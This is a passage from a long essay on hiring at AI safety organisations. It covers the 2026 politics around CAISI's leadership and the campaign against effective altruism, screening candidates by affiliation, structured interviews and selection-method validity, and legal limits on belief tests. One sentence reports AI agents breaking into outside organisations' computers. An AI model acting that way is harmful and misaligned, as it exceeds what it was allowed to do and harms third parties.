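Two years later, Collin Burns did lose a job there over an affiliation, though the affiliation was with an AI company. The Trump administration had by then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as its director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. They said the White House had forced Burns out and that officials were concerned because he had worked at Anthropic. Some senior White House officials hadn't known in advance that he had been selected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

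The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, gave no such reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It had chosen Chris Fall, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The two accounts are compatible, since the department could have preferred Fall because of Burns's past, but neither gives EA as the reason.

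Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote that Burns had moved across the country for the job and parted with valuable shares in Anthropic. If so, Burns lost the job despite having shown his commitment through sacrifices that employers rarely see and having removed an obvious conflict of interest.

Fall resigned after three months as director. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and one of its officials said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In April, though, the department had called him simply "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

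It still hadn't by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

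### The September campaign

The Trump administration turned against EA itself in September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development. By November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had already claimed that public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with effective altruists behind it (Roytburg, 2025).

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" that week. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric"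 to force the military into submission.

A memo against EA began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built EA's network. Amodei insists he isn't a member. His sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term either, but the adviser pointed out that her husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety.

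Anthropic does have ties to EA, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that they ran deep among the company's early staff and funders. But the adviser was wrong to treat ties as proof of what somebody believes. The memo also joined suspicion of Anthropic with suspicion of EA. These had been separate in April, when officials reportedly objected to Burns because of Anthropic and nobody mentioned EA.

Democrats and the left have criticised EA too. In October Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". Trump's allies accuse the movement of obstructing the AI industry, while other critics, such as Williams, think it is too close to the industry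 to stop it. People in both parties may therefore distrust a researcher with EA ties, for opposite reasons.

### Screening people out for their ties

An official who rejects candidates because of their ties to EA or Anthropic is also screening for values. He can't observe whether a candidate would slant her findings, so he looks at her associations, much as some AI safety employers look at a candidate's vocabulary to judge whether she cares about safety.

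Suppose 100 people apply for a federal job testing AI models, and 20 of them have ties to effective altruism. Three of those 20 would slant their findings, as would 7 of the other 80. If the hiring official rejects everyone with ties, he excludes 3 unreliable people and 17 honest ones. The share of unreliable people in the pool falls from 10 per cent to just under 9 per cent, though he probably thinks it has fallen much further.

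The screen could also lower the ability of the best remaining candidate, because people learn to test the most advanced models at only a few places. Suppose 15 of the 100 applicants have this skill, and 9 of them learned it at Anthropic or at a group that EA donors fund. The screen would leave 6. If ability among the 15 follows a bell curve, the expected ability of the best candidate falls from about 1.7 standard deviations above the 15's average to about 1.3.

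It is hard even to say whom such a screen should catch. Rao, who wants more checks on the movement's power, points out that EA has no membership card and that arguments about who belongs soon become pedantic. He looks instead at whether a recognisable set of ideas has shaped how someone acts, which no official could tell from a CV. Ines, the hospital security specialist, has never read anything by an effective altruist. If she joined a laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, the White House memo's author could still link her to EA in one step.

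Screening for EA ties also changes how people present themselves. When belonging to EA helped candidates get jobs, they had a reason to learn its language. Now that it can keep them out of a government post, they have a reason to drop the label, and an official who asks about it will mostly identify the candid ones. Anthropic has been working to distance itself from EA, according to Curi and Caputo. This may reflect what its leaders believe, but outsiders can't easily tell, because the leaders would have the same incentive to distance the company from EA even if they agreed with it.

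Governments have good reasons to reject some candidates for their connections. Someone who owns shares in a company shouldn't decide whether its models are safe, whatever her philosophy. She can remove that conflict by selling the shares, though, while a candidate can't undo past ties to a movement. A president may also reasonably want political appointees who support his policies. But VentureBeat described Christiano's job as non-political, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't require an opinion about how fast the industry should grow.

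AI safety employers who favour effective altruists can hardly object in principle when a government disfavours effective altruists. Their best objection is a practical one, that affiliation is weak evidence of how someone will behave in the job, but this applies equally to their own hiring.

### Would neutral hiring win more trust?

Some people in the field would reply that their opponents will attack them whoever they hire, and there is good evidence for this. Amodei became the campaign's main target even though he denied being an effective altruist. Dean Ball, the former adviser who defended Burns, had helped write the administration's AI plan. After he joined OpenAI, a senior official and a key Trump adviser attacked him over his views on regulation, as Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports. Forlini and Nolan describe the attacks on EA as a way to discredit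 wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation, and someone with that purpose would find another label if EA disappeared.

But the audience also includes people who aren't committed opponents. The legislators who complained about the grants came from both parties, and the NIST scientists, if VentureBeat's sources were right, were Christiano's future colleagues. People like these might listen to a field that looked less like one movement. Even hostile officials can change their minds. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a view then common in the administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model later led officials to start reconsidering. If so, the model's abilities influenced them more than the background of the people who had warned about such models.

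Funding is a more serious difficulty, because a laboratory could ignore values when hiring and still depend on EA donors. For example, Humans First, a pro-Trump campaign against dangerous AI, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Kremer, who was involved, said the original idea hadn't worked because left and right operate in completely different ways. That explanation didn't convince everyone. If a campaign whose spokeswoman accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of silencing Trump can't escape suspicion over its first donor, a research laboratory that still takes the money is unlikely to escape it by changing its interview questions.

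Funding ties to EA are also widespread. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so an official who rejected everyone with a financial link to EA would have to reject OpenAI's staff. A laboratory that wanted to look independent could seek other donors, but money from AI companies would raise a different suspicion. Neutral hiring probably does most to build outside trust when a laboratory already has several sources of funding.

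The campaign doesn't seem to have made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini and Nolan report that anti-AI sentiment appeared to grow after it began, and that 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch EA, finds such polls encouraging. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he also cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it.

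The polls are weak evidence of the campaign's effect. AI agents had been breaking into outside organisations' computers around the same time, which would frighten people whatever the Defense Department posted. People can also fear AI and still distrust the researchers who study its dangers. And few people had an opinion of EA to begin with. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, found that 12 per cent claimed to have heard of EA, but estimated that only 1 or 2 per cent really had. The campaign has presumably raised that figure, but EA probably still affects a laboratory's reputation much less with the public than with the officials and congressional staff who know what EA is.

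### Evaluators and advocates

How much ties to effective altruism should affect hiring depends on whom an organisation has to persuade. An advocacy group can do well without its opponents' trust, and may even benefit from their hostility. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had sponsored a bill that would require AI safety standards. Leading the Future, a campaign fund with $100 million to defend the AI industry, chose him as its first target, though he was far from the frontrunner in a crowded race. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack helped his campaign. A group that works by mobilising its own supporters loses little by hiring people who share its convictions, but one that wants to mobilise conservatives, as Humans First does, has more reason to worry about its ties to effective altruism.

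A government evaluator needs nearly everyone's trust. AI companies let it test their models voluntarily, and its findings are useful only if both parties accept them. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office described CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for America's leading AI companies. It also praised the centre for publishing its findings, including comparisons of Chinese and American models. Publishing findings lets sceptics check the work even if they dislike the people who did it.

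The administration's changes since then put that trust at risk from the other direction. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But the last row of the table shows how little an all-clear would reassure a senator who suspects political pressure. It lowers her estimate of the danger only from 20 to 16 per cent, while one from an evaluator she trusted would lower it to 3 per cent. Removing Burns as director because of his former employer is unlikely to have eased her suspicion, even if he would have favoured Anthropic, because it showed the remaining staff what they could lose their jobs for.

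An evaluator therefore has reason to avoid drawing most of its staff from EA, or from any one company or political party. This applies to the team as a whole, so the evaluator can still hire an effective altruist who is good at the work. If the senator knows that a researcher who expected the model to be safe took part in the tests and signed the warning, she has much less reason to attribute the warning to the other researchers' beliefs.

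## How to test for commitment without testing for agreement

A team whose members disagree about AI still needs people who will work carefully when nobody can check what they do. An employer can look for such people without asking whether they are effective altruists, longtermists or pessimists, but it has to first decide what to look for. One procedure for doing this has four steps.

1. Write down what the job needs, before reading any applications.
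2. Choose evidence for each need.
3. Score that evidence separately from ability, using different scorers where possible.
4. Keep the scores, and find out a year or two later whether they predicted anything.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure at an AI safety organisation and published the results, though research on hiring in other fields supports parts of it.

### What the job needs

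"Value-aligned" is too vague to score, so it is easier to start with what could go wrong. A researcher might discover that the laboratory's method for detecting deception doesn't work and keep quiet. Or she might stop looking for new dangers as soon as the standard tests are finished. Both failures are behaviors, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could avoid them as well as anyone.

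For each failure, the employer should ask how soon a manager would notice. A manager will notice within days if a programmer's code doesn't run, so ordinary management can deal with it. A failure that could stay hidden for years is worth screening for. The employer should also ask whether a new hire could learn what she lacks. Ines, the hospital security specialist, could pick up the field's vocabulary in a few months, so the employer can treat that gap as a training need.

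Opinions belong among the hiring criteria only if the job requires them. A campaign to pause AI development can reasonably want a spokesperson who favours one, but a laboratory that tests models doesn't need its testers to agree with the director about when AGI will arrive. One way to check is to imagine the most capable critic of the employer's views and ask which duties she would perform badly. If there are none, her opinions are irrelevant to the job.

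### Evidence and its weaknesses

The best evidence of commitment is usually something the candidate has already given up. An interviewer could ask about a time when she lost something by doing what she thought was right at work. Ines, for example, could describe reporting the flaw that her manager wanted to hide. The interviewer could then ask what she has done to reduce the harm from AI that worries her most, which would help show whether this willingness extends to the employer's purpose.

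Candidates' answers are hard to compare when their incomes differ. A consultant whose salary falls from £200,000 to £140,000 has given up 30 per cent, and a care worker who goes from £30,000 to £25,000 has given up 17 per cent. The care worker may well have made the bigger sacrifice, because she had so little to spare. Scorers should judge a sacrifice against what the person had, and count time and reputation as well as money. Some candidates, especially at 22, have never had to consider a big sacrifice. The employer should leave their score blank and look for other evidence, since a zero would penalise them for being young.

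A work test can include a real decision about safety. Suppose a candidate gets four paid hours to write a two-page summary of some impressive results. An hour-long check would reveal that some test questions had leaked into the model's training data, but she doesn't have time to both run it and polish the summary. Graders should count finding the leak towards ability, and reporting it or admitting that she didn't look towards conduct. Someone who misses the leak may care a great deal and just lack experience.

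Candidates behave well when they know someone is watching, so this test probably measures whether they recognise good practice more than how they will act in their third year. The trade-off must also be one that people would settle the same way even if they disagree about how dangerous AI will be. If the test asks whether a company should release a risky model, the answer will depend largely on how dangerous the candidate thinks AI is, and the employer will again be scoring candidates on their opinions.

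An employer can test whether candidates think fairly about its views by asking them to write the best case for those views and the best case against, in about 300 words each. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version, the "ideological Turing test", which a person passes if the other side's supporters can't tell that she isn't one of them. Candidates shouldn't reveal which case they believe. Staff who hold the views can score the case for them, and staff who reject them can score the case against. The exercise favours people who already know the arguments, so all candidates should get the same few articles a week beforehand. Even then, it is poor evidence of commitment, because a good barrister could write both cases without caring about either.

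In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. For the question about a choice that required a sacrifice, the scale might look like this.

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | General statements about values, with no example |
| 3 | An example in which the candidate acted but risked little |
| 5 | An example in which she accepted a serious cost and can explain what she weighed against it |

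People rehearse for such questions. Asking for details, such as who else was there and what happened next, makes an answer harder to invent, and a referee may be able to confirm it. A fixed scale can also consistently measure the wrong thing. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023) makes the general point that an interview is a method that can measure almost any skill or trait. If a score of 5 requires having attended the right conferences, a structured interview will reliably measure conference attendance instead of commitment.

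An interviewer from outside the field, perhaps a hospital safety officer or a retired auditor, can help keep the interview from becoming a test of agreement. She won't recognise the fellowships, so candidates will have to explain what they did there. But she could mistake a well-informed worry for jargon or be too impressed by ordinary technical work. She should score commitment and conduct and leave specialists to judge ability.

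Candidates will do some of the screening themselves if the job description is candid. In it, the organisation might explain that it thinks AI could kill a very large number of people, that some of its staff doubt this, that the pay is 40 per cent below what an AI company would offer, and that most of the research will probably fail. People who would hate such a job can stay away, and nobody has to judge their motives, though someone who badly needs a job will apply anyway. The drawback is that stating the organisation's belief attracts people who share it. Saying that sceptics are welcome may help a little, particularly if applicants can talk to a sceptic who works there.

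### How well selection methods work

For many years, employers took their figures on hiring methods from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why many of those figures were too high and compare them with their revised estimates from 2022. Each figure is a correlation between people's scores on a method and their job performance.

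The mistake arose when researchers adjusted the correlations upwards. They did this because people hired partly for their test scores have scores that vary less than those of all applicants, which makes the test look less accurate than it is. They based the adjustment on studies that had followed applicants into the job. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had mostly chosen them in other ways, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' would, and the adjustment was much too large for those studies.

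| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings | Chance that the higher scorer of two does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
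| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the 2022 averages into something easier to picture, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. If an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one who does better in a structured interview, it will choose the better worker 64 per cent of the time. With an unstructured interview, it will do only slightly better than by tossing a coin. (Later data lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests further, to 0.23.)

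The methods that do best are specific to the job, either reproducing part of the work or asking candidates what they did in similar situations. This supports asking about past choices instead of general values. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues averaged across every combination of five common methods and got 0.47 with the new figures, not far below the 0.51 from the old ones.

Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already know how to do the job, so an employer willing to train newcomers shouldn't use them to reject newcomers. White candidates also scored on average 0.67 standard deviations above Black candidates on work samples, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews, so an employer that relies mainly on work samples may hire fewer Black candidates.

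These figures describe overall job performance, not commitment. Studies usually measure performance by asking supervisors, who in a safety laboratory may not know whose research mattered. Integrity tests, which try to predict dishonest or unreliable behaviour, come closest to measuring conduct. They are respectably accurate on average, but their accuracy varies more from place to place than that of any other method in the table.

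### One scoring sheet, three jobs

An employer can use the same scoring sheet for very different jobs by changing the weights. On this sheet, candidates score from 1 to 5 on each quality. Conduct has no weight, but the employer rejects anyone who scores below 3 on it, however able they are.

| | Interpretability researcher | AI forecaster | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60% | 80% | 100% |
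| Commitment | 30% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Context | 10% | 20% | Not scored |
| Conduct (at least 3) | Reports results that undermine her own method | Keeps confidences and publishes her failed forecasts | Refuses improper payments and reports errors |
| Opinion about AI risk | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Commitment gets substantial weight for the interpretability researcher because she chooses many of her own problems and her results are hard to judge. Context gets a small weight because it saves some training.

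Scoring candidates for a forecasting job on their commitment to reducing harm from AI would count against the sceptics a forecasting group needs. The job does require care about getting the answer right, and that should show in a candidate's record. One common measure squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent to something that happened and 40 per cent to something that didn't would score (0.3² + 0.4²)/2, or 0.125. An employer would want dozens of forecasts before trusting the score.

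An accountant needs only skill and honesty. An employer that doesn't plan to score commitment shouldn't ask about it, because interviewers find it hard to ignore an answer they liked.

Here are two invented candidates for each job.

| Job | Candidate | Ability | Commitment | Context | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Leila | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Researcher | Tomas | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
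| Forecaster | Priya | 4 | – | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Forecaster | Sam | 5 | – | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Accountant | Grace | 4 | – | – | 4 | 4.0 |
| Accountant | Victor | 5 | – | – | 2 | Out |

Leila comes to AI safety from medical research and doesn't know the jargon, while Tomas already knows many people in the field. If the interviewers mistook context for commitment, they would give Leila a 2 for commitment and Tomas a 4, and Tomas would win by 4.6 to 3.2. With accurate scores, Leila is ahead by a tenth of a point, much less than the likely error. The result also depends on the weights. If ability counted for 70 per cent and commitment for 20, Tomas would win by 4.3 to 4.0. The employer should treat them as tied and collect more evidence, perhaps by paying both for a week's trial.

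Sam gets the forecasting job over Priya, even though he thinks fears about AI are mostly nonsense and she has worried about AI since school. Victor is a better accountant than Grace, but two former colleagues independently described how he had hidden an error from an auditor.

The people who score commitment and conduct shouldn't see the ability test results, because those could create the same halo effect that may have distorted mentors' ratings at MATS. For a job with a lot of power, the employer could raise the minimum conduct score to 4 and speak to people who have worked under the candidate as well as to her former managers.

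### Checking the scores later

When an employer hires someone, it should write down what would count as success. To assess commitment, colleagues might report after 18 months whether she dropped a failing project or admitted a mistake that nobody else had noticed. They shouldn't know her interview score.

A small laboratory will learn slowly from comparing commitment scores with later behaviour. If the correlation is 0.3 among 20 hires, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The laboratory would need about 44 hires to be reasonably confident that a result of 0.3 wasn't just luck. It would also have data only on people who did well enough to be hired, so it could give a few narrowly rejected candidates short contracts and see how they do.

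### Rules that apply whatever people believe

An interview can't guarantee how someone will behave four years into a job, so employers also need rules of conduct. After Mechanize was founded, one effective altruist suggested that a strong attraction to money, or a poor understanding of one's own motives, might predict trouble better than philosophical views. Interviewers can't measure either very well, but an employer can make rules about shares and fees. Such rules are a modest version of a compromise that some people proposed after the dispute over Mechanize, which would let people hold any opinion but set agreed limits on their conduct.

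An employer could require staff to declare any shares in AI companies, outside fees, and talks about a job with a company whose models they are assessing. Declaring a conflict doesn't remove it, so the rule should also cover what happens next. For example, it might bar staff who own shares in a company from signing an assessment of that company's models.

A rule against using confidential information for private gain should also cover former staff. It should list what is confidential, such as companies' unreleased models and plans, because a vague rule would frighten cautious people without restraining those willing to interpret it in their own favor. It also needs an exception for reporting danger or lawbreaking to the authorities, because the employer could otherwise use the rule to silence the people committed to safety whom it had tried to hire.

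Employers probably can't prevent another Mechanize with non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining or founding a rival after they leave. California, where many AI companies have their offices, treats these clauses as void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, it has also barred employers from putting void non-competes in employment contracts. English courts will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable, and a wish to slow down AI probably isn't such an interest. Employers in both places can still protect trade secrets and stop current employees from running a competing business.

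### Where the law limits a values test

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. It also protects people who lack a belief, as the judgment in the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs C Fairbanks v Change Grow Live* explains. The leading case is *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson*, decided in 2009 under earlier regulations. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change, and in the moral duties that follow from it, could qualify if the person genuinely held it. The judge set five conditions:

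1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information now available.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and doesn't conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

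Jordi Casamitjana relied on these conditions in his claim against his former employer, the League Against Cruel Sports, an animal charity. The Employment Tribunal (2020) accepted at a preliminary hearing that ethical veganism could be a protected belief. The charity had already conceded this, though the tribunal still had to check that the concession was sound. The hearing didn't settle whether the charity had treated him unlawfully.

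Colette Fairbanks, a former UKIP councillor, had less success. A drug and alcohol charity dismissed her after she shared offensive posts about immigrants, and a tribunal ruled that her support for Brexit was a political opinion, not a philosophical belief, according to Spencer West's *Tribunal Rules* (2024). Brightmine, an employment law service, stresses that each of these cases depended on its own facts, so someone with a similar belief might get a different result.

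No reported ruling in Britain or the United States seems to concern effective altruism. In Britain, a committed effective altruist would have a plausible claim to protection, since her belief governs her work and how much she gives away. The belief that AI endangers humanity, and that we therefore have a duty to act, resembles the one in the climate case, but a bare forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 looks more like an opinion based on current information. If effective altruism is protected, a laboratory that rejected Ines for not being an effective altruist could be in the same legal difficulty as one that rejected somebody for being one. British employers can require a particular belief if the job needs it and the requirement is proportionate, which would be easier to show for an EA organisation's chief spokesperson than for its accountant.

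In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by religion. Federal regulations extend this to moral or ethical beliefs that a person holds with the strength of traditional religious views, but a purely political or social philosophy generally doesn't count. It is hard to predict how a court would classify EA. Ines's Catholicism is clearly covered, so an interviewer who marked her down for feeling that she owes more to her parish than to strangers could expose the employer to a lawsuit.

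Federal law doesn't generally stop private employers from rejecting people for their politics, but some state and local laws do. The District of Columbia bans discrimination by political affiliation, and California and New York protect some kinds of political activity. The Civil Service Reform Act bars federal agencies from considering political affiliation when they fill career posts (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants*).

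### Two values tests that failed

Raymond discusses one of four short essay questions that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel office, told agencies to add to most job applications in May 2025. It asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and which of these were significant to them. Applicants for jobs as crane operators, air traffic control specialists and couriers of nuclear materials all got the question. It appeared in more than 70,000 job postings, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions that sued.

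OPM partly retreated in June 2025, after an association of public employees complained. It told agencies not to score the answers, use them as an "ideological litmus test" or screen out people who left the questions blank, according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025). But hiring managers and agency leaders would still read the answers. OPM's later guidance still required agencies to include the questions for most professional grades but let applicants skip them.

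This may have been worse than scoring the answers, because a score leaves a record that somebody can challenge. Without one, a manager who likes an applicant's declaration of loyalty can favour that applicant without ever saying why. Applicants who leave the space blank can't know how the manager will interpret that. Making a question voluntary also doesn't necessarily make it lawful. OnLabor's *The Loyalty Litmus Test in Federal Hiring* gives the example of disability, which an employer may not invite applicants to disclose voluntarily and then consider in hiring decisions.

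On 11 September 2026 a federal judge, George O'Toole, blocked OPM from requiring the question while the unions' case proceeds. He found that the question probably infringed applicants' freedom of speech, and that the unions were likely to show that the government had no legitimate interest in asking about applicants' political beliefs. He also found that he couldn't stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). Constitutional limits on government don't bind a private laboratory, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake. An agency that wants a conscientious crane operator can ask applicants about a time when they refused to lift an unsafe load.

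Many American universities tried something closer to a test of commitment. They asked candidates for academic jobs to write a diversity statement describing what they had done, and planned to do, for students and colleagues from under-represented groups. Supporters argued that teaching a varied group of students is part of the job, and that years of tutoring are good evidence that a candidate is willing and able to do it. Critics thought the universities were rewarding people for professing the right politics.

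Whether a hiring test measures commitment or agreement can depend on how it is scored. In a search for life scientists in 2018–19, the University of California, Berkeley, had 893 qualified applicants. A committee cut them to 214 by looking only at their contributions to diversity. Berkeley's scoring guide gave low marks to candidates who said they would ignore students' backgrounds and treat everyone the same. This penalizes an opinion about what fairness requires, and someone who holds that opinion might have spent every weekend for ten years tutoring poor teenagers.

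The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped asking for diversity statements in 2024. Its president said that compelled statements interfere with freedom of expression and don't work. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences dropped them the same year, and the University of California stopped requiring them in 2025. By then, several states had banned them at public universities. Political pressure had a lot to do with these decisions, so they don't prove that the statements picked the wrong people. There seems to be little evidence on whether candidates whose statements scored high went on to help students more.

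Berkeley's use of a written statement as the first filter is also worth avoiding, because statements are easy to write and tailor, especially with AI. An AI safety employer could test ability first, then interview only the 20 or so people who pass about their past choices, with follow-up questions.

### What field-builders could do together

One laboratory can't collect enough data to find out quickly whether its questions work, but a field-builder could combine results from many laboratories. If ten employers used the same questions and each hired ten people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would suggest a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.5. That range is wide, but it would show that the questions had some value.

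A field-builder could also run a shared entry assessment. One person interviewed about moving into AI safety suggested the Presidential Management Fellowship as a model. The fellowship recruited people with graduate degrees in any subject into the US government until the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Candidates took a single national assessment of whether they could analyse a problem, recommend what to do and communicate well. Government agencies recognised the result, and candidates who found a post had two paid years to see whether it suited them.

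The assessment is an attractive model for AI safety because it set a minimum standard without requiring candidates to know the government already. A shared test would also save time. If 500 people each apply to five employers and take a four-hour test for each one, they spend 10,000 hours on tests. A shared six-hour test would take them 3,000 hours. The federal government still does something similar on a smaller scale. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* lists schemes for pooled hiring and for sharing lists of candidates between agencies.

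AI safety has many employers with different aims, so passing a shared test couldn't guarantee anyone a job. The test should probably cover ability, clear reasoning and perhaps the exercise of arguing both sides, and leave each employer to judge how much commitment its jobs require. A field-builder could also train outside interviewers and lend them to small organisations. It could collect applicants' complaints and pass them on anonymously, since people seldom criticise the hiring process of an employer whose reference they may need later.

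A shared assessment might require vocabulary that outsiders lack if only the people who now run the field's training programmes wrote it. Including people from medicine, aviation safety and government would help. Even a good assessment will misjudge some people. At present, someone wrongly rejected by one laboratory can apply to another, but if every employer required the same certificate, a single mistake could keep her out of the whole field. Employers should therefore treat the certificate as one way into the field and keep considering people who don't have it.
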